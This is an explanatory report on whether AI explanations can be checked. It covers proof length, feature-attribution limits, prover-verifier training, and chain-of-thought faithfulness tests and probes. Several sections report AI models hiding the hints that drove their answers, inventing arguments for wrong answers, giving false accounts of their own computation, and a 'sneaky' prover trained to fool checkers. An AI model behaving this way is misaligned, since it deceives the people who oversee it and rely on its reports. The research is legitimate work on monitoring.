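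Peano arithmetic can also prove the sentence, by listing every text of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of it. That proof would be too long for anyone to write down. The argument in the previous paragraph took only a few lines because it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself can't prove.

Kurt Gödel discovered this general phenomenon. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, describes him as the first person to study the lengths of proofs, in a single short paper from 1936. Gödel claimed there that moving to a stronger system of arithmetic can shorten some proofs by more than any computable amount. In other words, for any rule that calculates a limit from the length of the short proof, there is a theorem whose proofs in the weaker system are all longer than that limit. Gödel counted the steps in a proof,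 whereas the googolplex sentence is about the number of symbols. He didn't publish a proof, but according to Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, Parikh and Krajíček later gave proofs, and Buss gave a general version.

Harvey Friedman found examples that don't refer to their own proofs, which addresses the objection that nobody needs a theorem that does. One states that in any long enough sequence of slowly growing trees (branching diagrams), some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic proves it, but the shortest proof is longer than a tower of a thousand twos, each the exponent of the one below. A stronger system has a short proof. These examples are rare, and they don't show that any particular result from an AI system lacks a readable proof. The four-colour theorem might have a short proof that nobody has found.

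When a developer fails to produce a short explanation, the reviewer usually can't tell whether one exists. Checking every proof within the page limit would settle the question, but even a modest limit allows far too many proofs to check. The rule's list of acceptable assumptions matters as much as its page limit, because a theorem whose proofs from one set of axioms are all impractically long may have a one-page proof from another.

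Gödel's result is about formal proofs, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that reads photographs. But such a model may rely on a pattern made of thousands of weak clues, and a one-page description of that pattern would have to leave most of them out. A reviewer could accept the simplified description or withhold the report. In the filter model, withholding such reports keeps r below 100% no matter how skilled the reviewer is.

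### What scores for each feature can reveal about a model

A rule that requires a causal account needs a method for producing one. Many developers use feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. In the bridge example, the features might be the brightness values of different parts of the photograph. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as an entirely black image or the photographs in the training data.

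*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods with two apparently desirable properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. If the crack score is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.2 for a black baseline image, the attributions must total 0.7. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

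A simple case shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the model does add up separate contributions, and one feature is the brightness of the date stamp, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.5 in the photograph. The two properties then require the stamp's attribution to equal its contribution at 0.5 minus its contribution at 0. The attribution is zero if the model ignores the stamp. It is also zero if the stamp's contribution falls at first, then climbs steeply and returns to its starting value at exactly 0.5, even though a slightly brighter stamp would then sharply increase the crack score. An engineer who sees only the zero can't tell which of these models she has.

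The theorem generalises this under two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the engineer is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a class that can combine any behaviour she might ask about in that range with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can.

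Suppose the engineer can use any test to decide from the attributions whether the model depends on the stamp. The test's sensitivity is its lowest chance of detecting the dependence among models that have it, and its specificity is its lowest chance of clearing a model among those that don't. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that specificity cannot exceed one minus sensitivity. A coin toss reaches that limit, with 50% for each. If the road authority used such a test as its filter, the highest pass rate among models that depend on the stamp would be at least as high as the lowest pass rate among models that don't.

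This result concerns what attributions can guarantee and doesn't imply that most of them mislead, so the team also studied more typical cases. They proved that for one very simple family of models, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction in which the model's output actually changes between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions revealed which features mattered and which direction of change would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Some simpler methods did much better on certain tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

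The theorem still allows several methods. Attributions work for linear models, where a feature has the same effect everywhere. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes very slightly, is reliable for small enough changes. And anyone who can run the model can change the stamp and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate. About 20,000 runs can detect whether a 5% change in ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. By their formula, a single feature would need about five runs, so the number of runs rises very quickly with the number of features.

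A rule that gave the road authority access to the model would therefore guarantee more than one that gave it a table of attributions. The authority would also have to ask a precise question, such as whether the date stamp can change the report, because no efficient test exists for whether an explanation is good in general.

Access to one model doesn't solve every problem, because developers retrain their models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means roughly that the ranking leaves no features tied, which differs from its meaning above. Suppose dark lines and rust stains nearly always appear together. One version of the bridge model might rely more on the lines, and an equally accurate version might rely more on the stains. The ranking must then change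 between versions, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two features tied. The core of the proof is four lines long, and the paper includes a version checked in Lean.

People outside the firm may get neither access nor a second explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single user who receives a single explanation from a remote service can't tell whether it is true or invented.

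### Training a system to be checkable

Since rewarding a system for passing is dangerous, developers could instead reward it for being easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with a training method based on a game between a prover and a verifier. They wanted readers to be able to tell whether a solution is right, which they call legibility. They distinguish this from an account of how the model reasoned, so in this report's terms they sought a justification, not a causal account.

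They first trained the prover, a language model from the GPT-4 family, solely to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution they were shown was correct. They were slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the trained model than those from the model before training.

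In the game, the prover plays two roles. The "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, a much smaller model, and the "sneaky" prover earns one for incorrect solutions that convince it. In each round, the verifier learns to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds, and then the prover learns to convince the new verifier. In the filter model, the helpful role is meant to raise r, and the sneaky role exposes the wrong solutions that the verifier needs in order to lower w.

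The team proved that an idealised version of this game has an equilibrium exactly when solutions are checkable, meaning that the helpful prover is always correct and convincing and no sneaky prover can fool the verifier. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of real language models. Training is also not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

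In practice, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and by the end the contractors could judge its solutions about as well as those of the original model. But it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that the team calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. A rule that accepted only answers from the more legible system would therefore lose many correct answers even before reviewers rejected any.

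The game also produced a model that is good at deceiving people. Contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately as training went on, although the team warns that this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. A very small verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a smaller verifier can check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the solver with its translator 56.9%, while a single prover trained with a method similar to the original game was right 22.3% of the time. That last figure may overstate the accuracy lost by training for checkability.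 Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover could also have scored low because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on human readers, so it is unknown whether people find them easier to check.

The translator is "faithful" only in that its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. Its text is a post-hoc explanation that may have little to do with how the solver found the answer, so it can serve as a justification but not as a causal account.

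The translator also has to present the solver's wrong answers. To discourage it from making them persuasive, Kim and Lee lower its reward the more convincing it makes them. They can do this because they have the answers to all the training problems, as Kirchner and colleagues did. Nobody has the answers for conclusions that are new enough to publish, so a developer would have to train the system on solved problems and hope that it stays checkable on unsolved ones. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one set of school maths problems and didn't test whether legibility carries over to other subjects.

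## Experiments on whether stated reasoning is the reason for the answer

A model's chain of thought can explain what caused its answer only if it is faithful. Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside the model by changing the question or the written reasoning.

### The hint test

The most common experiment plants a cause and then looks for it in the explanation.

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
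2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option. For example, they might add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they take the hint to be the cause.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint as a reason. Usually another language model, called the judge, does the reading.

If s answers switch to the hinted option and the chain of thought mentions the hint in m of those cases, the faithfulness rate is m/s.

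Language models don't always answer a question the same way twice, so some of those answers would have switched without the hint. In such cases the chain has no influence to report, but m/s still counts it as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues (2025), who ran the best-known version of the test at Anthropic, corrected for chance by assuming that chance switches fall evenly across the options. If each question has k options, k − 2 of them are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If o answers switch to one of these, then about o/(k − 2) of the switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. On that assumption, the corrected rate is

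m / (s − o/(k − 2)).

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with four options each, adding hints makes 300 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the other two. The chain of thought mentions the hint in 84 of the 300 cases, an uncorrected rate of 28%. The 40 other switches average 20 per option, so about 20 of the 300 were probably chance. Removing those leaves 280 cases and raises the rate to 30%.

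The correction matters much more when hints rarely change the answer. If only 50 answers had switched to the hinted option and 14 of their chains had mentioned the hint, the uncorrected rate would still be 28%, but the corrected rate would be 14 out of 30, or 47%.

### Results up to 2025

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to the prompt, such as a positional pattern in the answers to example questions. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

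In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, they inserted mistakes into a model's chain of thought or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. Models relied heavily on the chain in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

Those studies came before reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises tests of two such models by Chen and colleagues. When a hint had influenced the answer, the chain mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on a group of hints that included a message that the model had gained unauthorised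 access to the answer. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because the chains that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it.

The team also trained models on questions where they were rewarded for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose it in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned using the hint in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. A reviewer reading that argument would have seen no sign that the answer came from the hint.

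Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived. The questions were multiple-choice and easy enough that the models may not have needed a chain of thought to answer them.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues gave models standard yes-or-no questions, without planted hints, and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a different line of reasoning each time. At least one of those chains reaches a false conclusion, which suggests that something neither chain mentions is pushing the answer towards yes. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were still not entirely faithful. This method shows that unfaithful reasoning occurs without interference from researchers, but unlike a planted hint, it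 doesn't identify the real cause of the answer.

### Twelve open-weight models

Two models are a small sample, so Young ran the hint test on twelve reasoning models from nine families. All were open-weight, meaning their developers had released the trained models for anyone to run. He used 498 exam questions from two collections, MMLU and the harder GPQA Diamond, and six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models gave 35,856 answers to questions with hints and switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of them.

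With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the chain mentioned the hint as a reason in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful, and two models of the same size, 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models did better than older ones in both families where Young could compare them.

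The type of hint mattered about as much as the model. Chains mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, and 77.7% when it described how the automatic grader worked. The rate was 53.9% for a professor's opinion and only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given this answer in an earlier conversation. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations. If so, chains are more informative about influences that look improper than about ordinary ones, such as the date stamp on the bridge photographs.

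These rates are not corrected for chance switches, which may lower them slightly. Young's hints were also more explicit than Anthropic's, which could raise the rates. The rates are therefore better evidence that models differ in faithfulness than of how faithful any one model is.

### Right hints and wrong hints

Young, like many others, used only wrong hints. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method for faithful reasoning, explains why. If a model answers a question correctly without the hint and then switches to the wrong answer that the hint suggests, the hint very likely caused the switch. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, because a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer without options to choose from.

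Chains of thought seem to acknowledge hints that hurt the answer much more often than hints that help it. Young describes a 2025 experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. Its chains of thought acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time.

In 2026 researchers repeated Anthropic's test on thirty models, ten of them Claude models, and separated right hints from wrong ones. Every model was more faithful when the hint was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from the test's design. A right hint can affect the result only on questions the model first got wrong, and models often get such questions right when asked again without a hint. The test then wrongly counts the switch as caused by the hint. The usual correction doesn't solve this, because it is meant for chance switches spread evenly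 across the answers, and these land mostly on the right one. The researchers therefore asked each question the model had first got wrong five more times without a hint, and dropped the roughly 41% that it answered correctly at least once. The median gap fell to 19 points, but all thirty models were still more faithful when the hint was wrong.

The figures for right hints are also less certain because the samples were small. For most models, only 14 to 63 questions from MMLU and 11 to 83 from GPQA qualified. An automated research system ran the experiments under a person's direction, and the write-up reports about 85% confidence that its basic conclusions are correct. The direction of the gap is still consistent across models and with the results of Cornish and Rogers.

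The gap may arise because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to deal with the conflict in its chain, while a right hint causes no conflict and can go unmentioned. This is somewhat reassuring for a rule meant to stop false conclusions, since an influence is more likely to appear in the text when it leads the model to a wrong answer. But it also means that tests with only wrong hints overstate how often influences in general appear in the chain. The date stamp would have been a right hint on most of the training photographs, which is how the model came to rely on it.

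The same replication contradicts Anthropic's account of its newer models. In the May 2025 system card for Claude 4 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's testing), Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. In later cards, Anthropic wrote that it no longer had a workable test of faithfulness because recent models had stopped misbehaving in the way the test needs. The replication found that every Claude model still followed hints, less often than the older models but far more often than "hardly at all". Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored a user's opinion about the answer, but it still followed a leaked piece of grading code, and it followed a black square beside the hinted option on 24% of the eligible questions. Newer models do follow wrong hints less often, as Anthropic reported, but they still do so often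 enough to give the test cases to measure.

### Judges that disagree

R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The thirty-model replication's results for R1 also differed from Anthropic's: the model followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported. The replication found no explanation, but a faulty copy of the model is unlikely to be the cause because results matched across two companies that host it.

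The choice of judge explains at least some of the discrepancy in measured faithfulness. Claude Opus 4.8 classified many more of R1's chains of thought as faithful than Claude 3 Opus did on the same text. Claude 3 Opus's result was close to Anthropic's published figure. Nobody has a set of labels known to be correct, so it is unclear which judge is right.

Young measured the same problem by classifying all 10,276 chains a second time. His second method searched for telltale phrases first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate was 82.6% by this method and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chains. For the hint about a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. The ranking of the models also changed, although Young writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh by one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from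 third to ninth.

The methods disagree partly because mentioning a hint isn't the same as relying on it. In one example from the replication, R1's chain worked through a rule of contract law, arrived at option B, and then added that data attached to the question confirmed B. Claude 3 Opus counted this as faithful because the chain mentioned the hint, but Claude Opus 4.8 counted it as unfaithful because the legal argument would have led to B anyway. Both readings are reasonable. If the legal argument did produce the answer, the chain is faithful and counting it as a failure is wrong.

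Other versions of the test give much lower rates of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that the test classified at least 80% of chains as unfaithful for every model, task and type of hint they tried. Their judge agreed with their own labels only 80% of the time. Because measured faithfulness ranges from under 20% to about 90%, a regulator could not set a meaningful pass mark without also specifying the hints and the judge.

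### Hints that take work to use

Copying a hinted letter takes almost no reasoning, so the model has little need to write anything about it. If the hint requires a calculation, the model may have to write out the calculation in its chain of thought, where a reader can see it. Emmons and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models. Models rarely used a complex hint without mentioning it. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 17 percentage points more often than it gave the same answer when there was no hint.

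The replication counted only questions that the model could answer correctly without help. For one model that Emmons and colleagues used, this requirement roughly halved the rate at which it followed complex hints. The earlier result therefore reflected both reliance on the hint and mistakes on questions that were too hard for the model.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that we think of a model's chain of thought less as a story about its reasoning and more as a scratchpad that helps it with long or complicated tasks. A scratchpad can reveal a great deal even if it leaves out some of what influenced the answer.

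This is probably the best argument for relying on chains of thought when a conclusion is hard to reach. A long proof or a complicated diagnosis takes many steps, and a model that needs to write them down will show a reader most of them. But a simple bias can still change the result without appearing in the chain of thought. For example, the bridge model can associate a date stamp with a crack without any calculation.

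### Planting a reason in the reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a thought in the model's reasoning instead of changing the question, as hint tests do. They asked three open-weight reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which one item nearly always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. Then they began the model's reasoning with a reason to leave that item out and let the model continue.

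Some of the planted reasons were extreme, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Others were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The team then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, and counted how often it gave the planted reason as its own. Each model wrote 100 lists for every request and type of reason.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Planted reason reported, extreme | Planted reason reported, plausible |
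|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time, so the text of the chain clearly affected the answer. This is good evidence that chains are not just decoration, at least for these models and for lists that have no correct answer. A model might be harder to divert from a calculation.

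The models' later explanations were much less reliable. They seldom reported an extreme reason and often substituted an innocuous one, such as a wish to cover a variety of fields. People asked why they had chosen a pair of stockings did something similar. Hao and colleagues also interpreted activity inside the smallest model as a sign of a tendency to please the user.

The figures for plausible reasons may be too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question when a model had left the item out, but it reports 30,000 follow-ups, one for every list with a planted reason. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of the plausible cases, so it had no omission to explain in those cases. If only the other 56.4% count, it gave the planted reason in up to 63% of its explanations, rather than 35.3%. The same adjustment raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%, so the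 main finding still holds.

The result suggests that a publication rule would do better to require the reasoning a model writes before its answer than an explanation requested later. A journal that asked the developer to have the model explain its finding would get the later explanation, which is less reliable.

### Deleting one step at a time

If the steps in a chain are the reasons for the answer, removing one should sometimes change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested this on sixteen models. They defined necessity as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share of steps that produce the same answer on their own. Their combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). For example, if a chain has six steps, two of which change the answer when removed individually and one of which produces the same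 answer on its own, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

On school maths problems, necessity was 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two smaller models derived from R1. It was 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi-K2.5 had a necessity of only 1.4%, even though writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy from 2% to 96%. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, because the model needs to write a chain but no particular step in it seems to matter. They conclude that most of the leading models produce decorative reasoning, and that training by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes the steps count. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful outputs.)

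That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The test gives the model the original question and the remaining steps, so a capable model can work out the missing step again. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model can reach the answer without the step, but not whether the step influenced the original answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that a chain can be useful even if it seldom changes the answer. A model that checks its first guess may confirm it nearly every time and still catch an error in a few per cent of similar problems.

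Several steps may also support the answer independently. If either of two complete arguments leads to the answer, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, and necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty object that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would then imply an absurd number of separate lines of reasoning, at least a thousand, but two are enough to produce a figure that low. Likewise, if an ultrasonic echo and a visible crack each support the weld report's conclusion, deleting either leaves the conclusion supported, and the report is better for having both. A rule that rewarded necessity would discourage this redundancy.

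The measurements are also sensitive to errors in how the models' answers are read. In one task, sorting news articles by topic, the program that read the answers was picking up the wrong words. Fixing it raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still has 36% accuracy and 76% necessity on the same task, similar to Claude's scores before the fix. Basu and Chakraborty attribute Gemini's result to real mistakes by the model.

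Ye and colleagues used a finer measure in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). They corrupted individual steps while keeping the text coherent, and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. Beyond a certain point in the chain, further steps contributed very little. Basu and Chakraborty put that point at 70 to 85% of the way through. This suggests that the last part of a chain, often the tidiest to read, may be the least informative about what produced the answer.

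### Trying to make explanations faithful

Asking for better explanations doesn't seem to be enough. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote longer chains of reasoning, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Anthropic trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems to test whether it would come to rely on its chain of thought and therefore report more of its reasoning there. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

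Developers can also reward a model directly for doing well on a faithfulness test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the gains often don't carry over to other tests. A model may improve on a test that edits its chain of thought but not on a similar test that edits it differently. A developer could therefore train a model to pass whichever test a rule requires without making its explanations more faithful in general.

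*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proposes changing the answer to fit the explanation. A second model checks whether the explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, the system removes the hint and asks the question again, so the final answer can't depend on it. The paper proves that this gives a perfect score on the hint test if the first model always gives the same answer to the same input and the second model never makes a mistake.

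In the bridge example, the firm would mask every part of the photograph that the explanation doesn't mention, run the model again and publish only the new answer. This is much more practical than requiring a full account of the computation, but it works only for influences that can be removed from the input. A bias the model learned in training would remain.

### The text that readers receive

Most of these experiments examined the full chain of thought, but people often see only the answer and a short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) checked the chain and the visible answer separately. Among 10,506 cases in which one of the twelve open-weight models had followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared only in the chain in 55.4%, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, none of 819 answers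 mentioned the hint, although 93% of the chains did.

This comparison relied on keywords, some of which, such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", are common in ordinary writing. Chains are much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain these words by accident. The gap is probably smaller than measured, but accidental matches can hardly explain all of it. A reviewer who reads only the published explanation will miss influences that appear only in the chain.

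Many developers no longer release the full chain. In the thirty-model replication, several recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models provided only a summary of their reasoning, so the judge had to assess the summary. GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints, and their summaries rarely mentioned the hints. The hints may have been missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summaries. Hao and colleagues excluded closed models from their experiment because they couldn't access the chains.

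OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. A summary of that reasoning can also leave out the real reason for an answer, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the reasoning or the summary omitted it. If a rule accepted a chain of thought as an account of what caused the answer, the checker would therefore need the original text and the ability to test it by running the model again on altered questions.

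## Measurements inside the model compared with what it says

Hint tests use a model's answers to infer what influenced the model. Anyone with a copy of the model can also measure its computation directly and compare the measurements with what the model writes. If a rule requires a causal account, these measurements could serve as a check on the model's explanation or even replace it.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

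A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. The activations hold the intermediate results of the computation, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from the activations. Engineers could run the bridge model on thousands of photographs, note which ones have a date stamp, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new photographs, the activations contain information about the stamp, but the model may not use that information to produce its crack report.

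To find out whether the model relies on the stamp, the engineers have to change the activations while the model runs and watch the output. If they erase the pattern that represents the stamp and the report changes from "crack" to "sound", the model was relying on it.

An attribution graph maps many of the influences that led to one particular output. Its nodes are features, which are patterns of activation that often match something people can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. Its arrows show which features strengthened or weakened which others. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, researchers draw the graph from a replacement model, in which more readable components imitate some of the original ones. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening in that model.

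### Explanation images that hardly depended on the model

Researchers learned the need for such tests from saliency maps, an older tool that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. The classifier could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its answers should have changed a great deal.

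Maps from some methods did change, including those that simply use the gradient. But maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the team scrambled the upper layers, and still outlined the object in the picture, much as a program that only detects edges would.

A map like that would outline the dark line on the weld no matter what the bridge model had relied on, and an inspector would find it convincing because a crack has edges. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because the impossibility theorem for feature attribution shows that a method can depend on the weights and still fail to reveal which features mattered.

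### Answers that are settled before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early a model's final answer can be predicted as it writes its chain of thought. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mainly require recall, and harder ones from GPQA Diamond, which take several steps. They cut each chain off at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways.

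1. A probe read the activations up to that point.
2. The model had to answer immediately, without the rest of its reasoning.
3. A second language model, the monitor, read only the text so far and named the answer that the text had indicated, if any.

If the probe identifies the answer long before the monitor does, the answer can be read from the activations before it can be read from the text. The team calls such reasoning performative.

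On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. The team summarised the difference in a score that compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy change along the chain. A score near zero means they change at about the same rate.

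| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1 scores far lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones. The gap is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose score on the hard questions is still more than half its score on the easy ones.

When an MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the eventual answer was above 90% throughout, so the chain reads like deliberation but records very little of it. Another MMLU question asked what a line of Python code would print, and R1 at first leaned towards the answer for an older version of the language. When the chain reached the difference between the versions, the text and the probe's prediction both switched to another answer, so this chain seems to reflect a real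 change.

Turning points in a response, such as "wait" or a sudden realisation, give a reader without a probe only weak evidence that the model was undecided. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the detailed figures for R1 on MMLU show a weaker contrast. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. Those responses still contained about 2 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The team also found no consistent pattern in whether turning points came before or after shifts in the probe.

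If the answer is already settled, stopping the chain early should reduce accuracy only slightly. According to the abstract, stopping when the probe's confidence is high saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence threshold. In the paper's main example, R1 keeps 97% of its accuracy with 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and 50% fewer on GPQA Diamond. So even on hard questions, a good part of the text may come after the model could have answered.

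The later text can still be useful. A model that checks its answer will usually confirm it, but the few answers it corrects may justify the checking. Failure to find an early answer would prove little, because the result depends on the probe. Simple probes that read one token at a time performed near chance on this task, and only probes that combined activations from the whole chain so far succeeded.

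These results fit the earlier finding that models write down more of what they use when the task requires calculation. But a question's difficulty depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that the answer was predictable earlier in the chain for larger R1-family models than for smaller ones. As models improve, more of their chains may be arguments for answers they could have given at the start. A rule shouldn't treat such arguments as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

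### How a model adds 36 and 59

The probe shows when an answer becomes available but not how the model got it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, reaches its answers. When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two calculations in parallel.

1. One group of features estimates the size of the sum. It combines "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92".
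2. Another group looks only at the last digits. It works like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5.
3. The two results together give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The team then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method children learn at school, and the graph contained no sign of it. The team also drew a graph for the conversation in which they asked the question, and found the same features active.

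The model's explanation is a sound justification, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95, but it is false as an account of how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add through a separate process that rewards correct predictions.

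Graphs can also support a model's explanation. In one test, the model received the symptoms of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and wrote that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, although the word did not appear in the question. When the team suppressed those features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct problems it had also represented. The reason the model gave matched something that affected its answer.

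In another medical example, the model suggested asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. The team couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or had picked a symptom that goes with both.

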